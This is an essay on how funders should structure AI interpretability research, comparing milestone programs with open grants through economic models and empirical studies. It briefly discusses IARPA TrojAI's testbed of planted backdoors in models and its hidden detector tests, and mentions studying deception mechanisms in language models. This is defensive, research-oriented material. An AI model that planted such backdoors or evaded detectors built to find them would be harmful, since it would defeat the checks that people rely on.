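Milestones help teams work together. DARPA could require a machine learning group and a group of interface designers to demonstrate one working prototype together on a fixed date. Without the date, each group could wait for the other.

Milestones also force tests that researchers might put off. One team learned from TrojAI's hidden test that detectors that did very well on the released models failed on new ones. A grant holder with no such test might have published those detectors.

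Finally, milestones let a funder stop weak work. Suppose an agency plans to pay ten teams $1 million a year for four years. If it drops the five weakest after one year, it saves $15 million, almost enough to fund four more teams for the full period. The saving is only worthwhile if first-year results show which teams are weakest, and a team that spent the year building a new tool may have few results by then.

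The case for open grants is that researchers know things that officials often learn only years later from published papers, such as which method almost works and which popular idea keeps failing in the laboratory. NSF was already helping to fund network dissection before DARPA's first explainability teams met. In their overview of research funding, *Scientific Grant Funding*, Azoulay and Li judge that grants are likely to be a better way to support early, exploratory science than patents, prizes or procurement contracts. A prize pays only after success, and a procurement contract usually needs a description of the product. Neither suits a researcher investigating whether a language model has a mechanism for deception, because the model may not have one.

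### A choice over two years

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) uses an economic model to show why early tests can discourage new methods. In the model, a team chooses between a method with a known success rate and an untested one. The untested method is less likely to succeed at first, but trying it shows the team whether to keep using it.

Suppose an interpretability team has two years of funding and can produce at most one success a year. Its known method succeeds with probability 0.40 each year. A new method has a 0.35 chance of succeeding every year and a 0.65 chance of never succeeding. If only the first year counts, the team should use the known method.

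Over two years, the known method yields 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 expected successes. If the team starts with the new method and goes back to the known one after a failure, there are two cases:

- The new method is sound, and the team succeeds twice. This contributes 0.35 × 2 = 0.70.
- The new method is unsound, so the team fails in the first year and uses the known method in the second. This contributes 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26.

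The total is 0.96, so the team should try the new method. Exploring is worthwhile here under Manso's formula if the new method has at least a 0.25 chance of being sound.

The calculation changes if a failure in the first year ends the funding. A team that uses the known method then gets a second year only if it succeeds in the first, so it can expect 0.40 + (0.40 × 0.40) = 0.56 successes. A team that tries the new method can expect 0.70, because it can no longer return to the known method if the new one fails. The new method is still the better choice, but the minimum chance of success that makes it worth trying rises from 0.25 to 0.28. If that chance were 0.26, a team would try the new method with two guaranteed years (0.82 expected successes against 0.80) but not if a first-year failure ended the funding (0.52 against 0.56).

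A team that cares mainly about keeping its staff may be more cautious than these totals suggest, because under the threat of cancellation the known method gives it a 40% chance of a second year and the new method only 35%. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) write in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* that when budgets are uncertain, ambitious research can be very risky for US researchers whose salaries come from grants.

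Stopping a method is also different from stopping a team in this example. A failure in the first year proves that the new method is unsound, but the team is still as good as before at using the known one. If the agency ends the contract and immediately hires an equally good replacement, its expected total goes back to 0.96. But the original team still risks losing its contract, and may choose its method accordingly.

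Manso mainly asked what a funder should reward when it can see results but not how hard a team tried something new. The table gives the probability of each sequence of results in the example with two guaranteed years.

| Results | Known method throughout | New method first, known method after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Success, then failure | 0.24 | 0 |
| Failure, then success | 0.24 | 0.26 |
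| Failure, then failure | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Manso found that a funder who wants a team to explore should pay nothing extra for early success and reward success later. This is because an early success followed by a failure could only have come from the known method, while two successes are more than twice as likely if the team explored than if it used the known method. In some cases, the funder should even reward early failure. A series of short contracts is less effective at encouraging exploration, because the funder has to commit in advance to rewards that depend on later results.

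Manso found that exploration still requires timely feedback, because a team needs to know when to change course. Cancellation is not always harmful either, since the threat of it also discourages people from doing no work at all. The model roughly supports frequent tests with few early penalties. TrojAI's leaderboard gave teams feedback much faster than an annual grant report does.

The model assumes that everyone can recognize a success. A funder can recognize one when a detector finds a planted backdoor, but often can't when a researcher says that a group of units represents honesty.

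### Does patience change what scientists do?

Ederer and Manso tested the argument in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* One group received a fixed wage, another a share of all profits, and a third a share of the profits from the second half only. The third group, who could make early mistakes without losing pay, explored more and were more likely to discover a new strategy. The experiment differs from research funding in that profit is easy to measure and participants did not risk their careers by failing.

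The best-known evidence from real science is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who depended on NIH grants with shorter review cycles. The institute, a US charity, supports people rather than specific projects and tolerates early failure.

The study gave more weight to NIH scientists whose earlier careers resembled those of the Howard Hughes group, then compared how each group's output changed. If the Howard Hughes group went from 10 papers to 16 and the NIH group from 10 to 12, the estimated effect would be 4 papers. In the main estimate, a Howard Hughes appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39%, and publications among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The Howard Hughes scientists also had more flops, as one would expect if they were taking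 more risks.

However, the institute chose its own scientists and may have spotted people who were about to do their best work. Weighting can't correct for that unless the signs appear in the records. The institute's terms also differed from NIH's in several ways, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from tolerating failure, from longer funding, or from not requiring preliminary results.

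The study compares patient funding with less patient funding. Both groups largely chose their own problems, so it doesn't directly compare open grants with milestone programs, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for open grants. DARPA could, in principle, set a problem and still fund work on it patiently.

Newer research suggests that open grants are often less tolerant of risk than their supporters hope. Franzoni and Veugelers, whose review was revised in January 2026, describe several examples:

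- **NIH renewals.** Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) found that standard NIH grants whose first results showed more risk-taking had a renewal rate 4% to 9.5% lower than others.
- **The ERC.** Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) found that applicants with a record of highly novel papers were less likely to win, even though the ERC was set up to fund risky research. The penalty was larger for early-career scientists, except at top institutions. Early-career applicants who were turned down then did less highly novel work.
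- **The Novo Nordisk Foundation.** Feliciani and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of proposals to this private Danish funder. Individual reviewers scored novel and conventional proposals about equally. After the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones with the same scores, when the average success rate was 21.4%.

These researchers mostly measured novelty by new combinations of words, topics or cited journals. An unusual combination can also be a bad idea, so some of the penalty may have been deserved. But the same pattern at several funders makes it hard to assume that a panel of scientists will favor exploration. A program manager with DARPA's authority can back an idea that a panel would reject, but none of the three studies tested whether managers do this.

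### Can a funder buy a change of subject?

A solicitation can redirect research only if scientists respond to it. According to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), NIH's targeted calls, which set aside money for a disease, population or method, became increasingly popular even though nobody had established how far scientists would change direction in response.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how hard it is for scientists to change topics, based on the NIH funding calls they chose to answer. In its model, a scientist weighs the money on offer against the likely competition and the difficulty of moving to a new topic. If a generous call with few competitors still attracts hardly anyone from a neighboring field, moving must be very difficult. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, scientists were much more likely to pursue a call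 close to their existing work.

According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), persuading a scientist to shift their research by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies an increase from about $333,000 to about $1.33 million. AI Forge's cap of $1.5 million for one year is slightly above the higher figure. The UK Alignment Project's average grant of about £450,000 is well below it, so on these figures it would mostly attract people already working on related topics.

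Changing subject may cost less in interpretability than in biology. A biologist may need new animals, equipment and staff, while a machine learning researcher can sometimes start by downloading another model. Researchers can also reword nearly the same work to fit a new funding call, which would make changing subject look cheaper than it is.

Targeted calls can be worthwhile despite their high costs. Myers had put the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research at about the same level in the 2018 version, but concluded in the published version that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. However, Hill and colleagues (2025), whom Franzoni and Veugelers cite, found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new papers have. This matters for the Alignment Project, which also invites economists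 and mathematicians to work on AI, although outsiders may contribute ideas that specialists would miss.

### Open and specified topics at the Air Force

The strongest evidence on who should choose the problem comes from a US Air Force program for small businesses. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied two kinds of competition that ran at the same time. In one, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In the other, a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

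Three evaluators scored each application, and the budget determined how many won. Companies just above the cutoff are probably very similar to those just below it, so a jump in later success at the cutoff is good evidence that the award caused it. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. The main sample had 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program.

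| Later result | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a specified award |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside the program | +11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | No significant effect |
| Any patent | +8.9 points | Negative, weak evidence |
| Patent of above-median originality | +7 points | No significant effect |
| More awards from the same program | No effect | Positive, weak evidence |

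The open awards did better than the specified awards although they were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months compared with $150,000 for nine months. The specified awards seemed mainly to help companies win more awards of the same kind.

Two checks by Howell and colleagues suggest that openness itself helped. The first addressed the possibility that the result came from the different companies that open competitions attracted, including more from Silicon Valley and other technology centers. Among 507 companies that had first applied for a specified topic and later for an open one, winning an open award still raised the chance of a defense contract by 15.1 percentage points. The second check compared specified topics with each other, treating a topic as less specific if it drew more varied proposals. Winners of the less specific topics produced more patents and more highly cited ones.

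The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the effects is uncertain, and Howell and colleagues urge caution. Their explanation also depends on a commercial market. Companies were already developing products for private customers, and an open call let them show the military a use it hadn't thought of. AI Forge exists partly because officials believe the problems it addresses have no immediate commercial use. If they are right, companies have fewer ready-made solutions to offer in response to an open call.

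The specified Air Force topics were also far narrower than DARPA's call for explainable AI, which named a goal and two application areas but accepted almost any technical approach. The study is therefore better evidence against specifying a product in detail than against setting a broad problem.

### When DARPA's approach fits

Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research: Promises and Challenges of the ARPA Model* (2019) that DARPA's approach suits research with a practical mission, on a young technology, in a field where the usual combination of companies and universities is not producing enough progress. A new technology's performance often improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Near the start, a modest amount of money may be enough to find out whether rapid improvement is close. The approach also relies on program directors who can design a program,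 choose projects and change them along the way.

Interpretability clearly meets the first two conditions. Military operators need to know why a system failed, and researchers can still explain only parts of large models. The third condition is less certain, because AI companies already do much of this research.

AI Forge also manages projects less closely than is usual for this approach. Its council sees results after a year, whereas DARPA's earlier teams had a program manager and regular reviews, which gave the agency more chances to help or redirect a struggling project.

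### Where the programs stand

In slides titled *ARPA*, Fuchs (2019) places funders on two scales. The first runs from ideas that investigators propose to ideas that serve a mission, and the second measures how much control program staff have over investigators. Her example at the investigator-led end is Howard Hughes, and her example at the other end is DARPA.

The table keeps her first scale, which measures who sets the problem. It replaces her second with a scale for how the funder scores results, which is easier to compare from public documents. On the problem scale, 1 means the researcher chooses freely and 5 means the funder defines the task. On the scoring scale, 1 means there is no set test after the award and 5 means every team takes the same hidden test. The ratings are rough, and most could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

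| Program | Who sets the problem | How the funder scores results |
|---|---|---|
| ERC grants | 1: the researcher | 1: reports, no set test |
| Ordinary NSF grants | 1: usually the researcher | 1: reports, no set test |
| NSF and Amazon, Fairness in AI | 2: the researcher, within a theme | 1: reports, no set test |
| UK Alignment Project | 2: the researcher, guided by a list of problems | 3: milestones agreed for each project |
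| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 3: the researcher, within detailed safety requirements | 2: the team's own validation plan |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | 3: the university proposes a service that NSF approves | 2: delivery of the service, software and training |
| EU collaborative projects | 4: the Commission's topic text | 2: deliverables and mostly self-chosen indicators |
| DARPA Explainable AI | 4: DARPA sets the goal and required parts | 3: each team's user study, scored for its design |
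| AI Forge | 4: a list of challenges | 3: a demonstration to the council |
| IARPA TrojAI | 5: IARPA and its evaluators | 5: a common hidden test |

Most programs in which the funder chose the problem still lacked a common test. EU consortia had to fit the Commission's topic but could largely choose their own indicators, so they gave up some freedom without gaining fair comparison, the main benefit of milestones. TrojAI made fair comparison possible but had to define the task narrowly.

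A funder can hardly let teams choose their own problems and still give them all the same test, because different problems need different tests. But a funder that uses a common test can let teams choose their own methods, as TrojAI did. Its teams tried approaches as different as reconstructing triggers and calculating statistics from weights.

### When a measure replaces the goal

Interpretability as a whole has no agreed measure of success, but funders can measure parts of it. A user study can show whether explanations help people make better decisions, and a causal intervention can show whether a particular unit affects an answer, though neither shows that a researcher understands the model.

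A funder can specify a good test in advance if it can create cases with a known answer. IARPA could do this in 2019 because researchers had already shown how to plant a backdoor in a model. The evaluators knew which models had backdoors, even though nobody had a reliable way to find them. Funders can't yet build a large language model in which every mechanism is known, so they can't write an equivalent test for understanding one.

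In practice, funders measure something that usually accompanies what they want. Rewarding it can stop it from being a reliable sign of what they want. Manso cites a 1991 result by Holmstrom and Milgrom that when an employer pays more for one part of a job, workers shift their attention away from the other parts.

Suppose a funder wants tools that find the causes of AI agents' failures. It plants 100 failures by briefly retraining an agent, and scores each tool on how many it explains. One team builds a tool that traces causes, and it scores 70. Another team notices that the retraining leaves a recognizable change in the weights, and builds a tool that looks for that change. It scores 95. On 100 failures that arose naturally, the first tool would explain 60 and the second 10. But the funder sees only the scores on planted failures, so it renews the second team's contract instead of the first's.

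This can happen without anyone cheating, because the second team may believe it has found a general method and will learn otherwise only from failures produced in some other way. TrojAI's evaluators reduced the risk by changing the models from round to round, which exposed detectors that had worked on only one kind of model. Another safeguard, implied by Holmstrom and Milgrom's result, is to tie less money to the score when it measures only part of the goal. That also weakens the pressure to perform, which was one reason for having milestones.

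Funders also judge open grants by proxies, usually papers and citations. Wang and colleagues (2017), whom Franzoni and Veugelers cite, found that novel papers take longer to become highly cited and appear in less prestigious journals, so early citation counts favor conventional work. Citation counts can also favor an explanation method that is popular but wrong. Researchers had used Guided Backpropagation for about four years before it failed Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks.

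The danger is greater with a milestone program's stand-in measure because everyone in the program works toward it at once. It is also easier to detect, since the test is explicit and outsiders can criticize it. A grant panel's preferences are harder to detect, and Feliciani and colleagues needed ten years of one foundation's records to find a penalty of less than two percentage points.

Governments could sensibly fund open projects while researchers are still working out what to measure, then add common tests for the parts with known answers. They would need to replace these tests regularly, as TrojAI's experience with newer kinds of backdoor showed.

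### How far the evidence carries over

None of these studies looked at interpretability, and the differences do not all point the same way.

A biology experiment can take months, while a researcher may be able to test an idea about a language model in a day. One year of AI research may therefore contain several of the periods in Manso's model. A team on a 12-month award could try a new method, fail by month four and still return to a known one before its demonstration. Short awards may therefore do less harm in AI than in medicine, though this advantage is smaller for slow work such as recruiting analysts for a user study.

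The two studies also measured different outcomes from those that public interpretability programs often aim for, such as free software or faithful explanations. The Howard Hughes study counted papers and citations, and the Air Force study counted contracts, investment and patents. None of these counts would show whether a program had achieved its aims, since an open call could increase patents without producing any faithful explanations.

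The recipients differ too. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports scientists with excellent records, and giving less experienced researchers the same freedom might produce fewer successes. The Air Force program funded companies, which could raise private money after a good result, whereas a university laboratory usually has to apply for another grant.

Finally, interpretability programs are too small for the best of these methods. Howell and colleagues had data on thousands of companies and still got wide confidence intervals. DARPA's Explainable AI program had only eleven development teams. Of the roughly 100 proposals on the UK Alignment Project's shortlist, perhaps 20 were close enough to the cutoff for a fair comparison. If 10 of those were funded and 10 were not, six successes in the funded group against three in the other could easily be due to chance.
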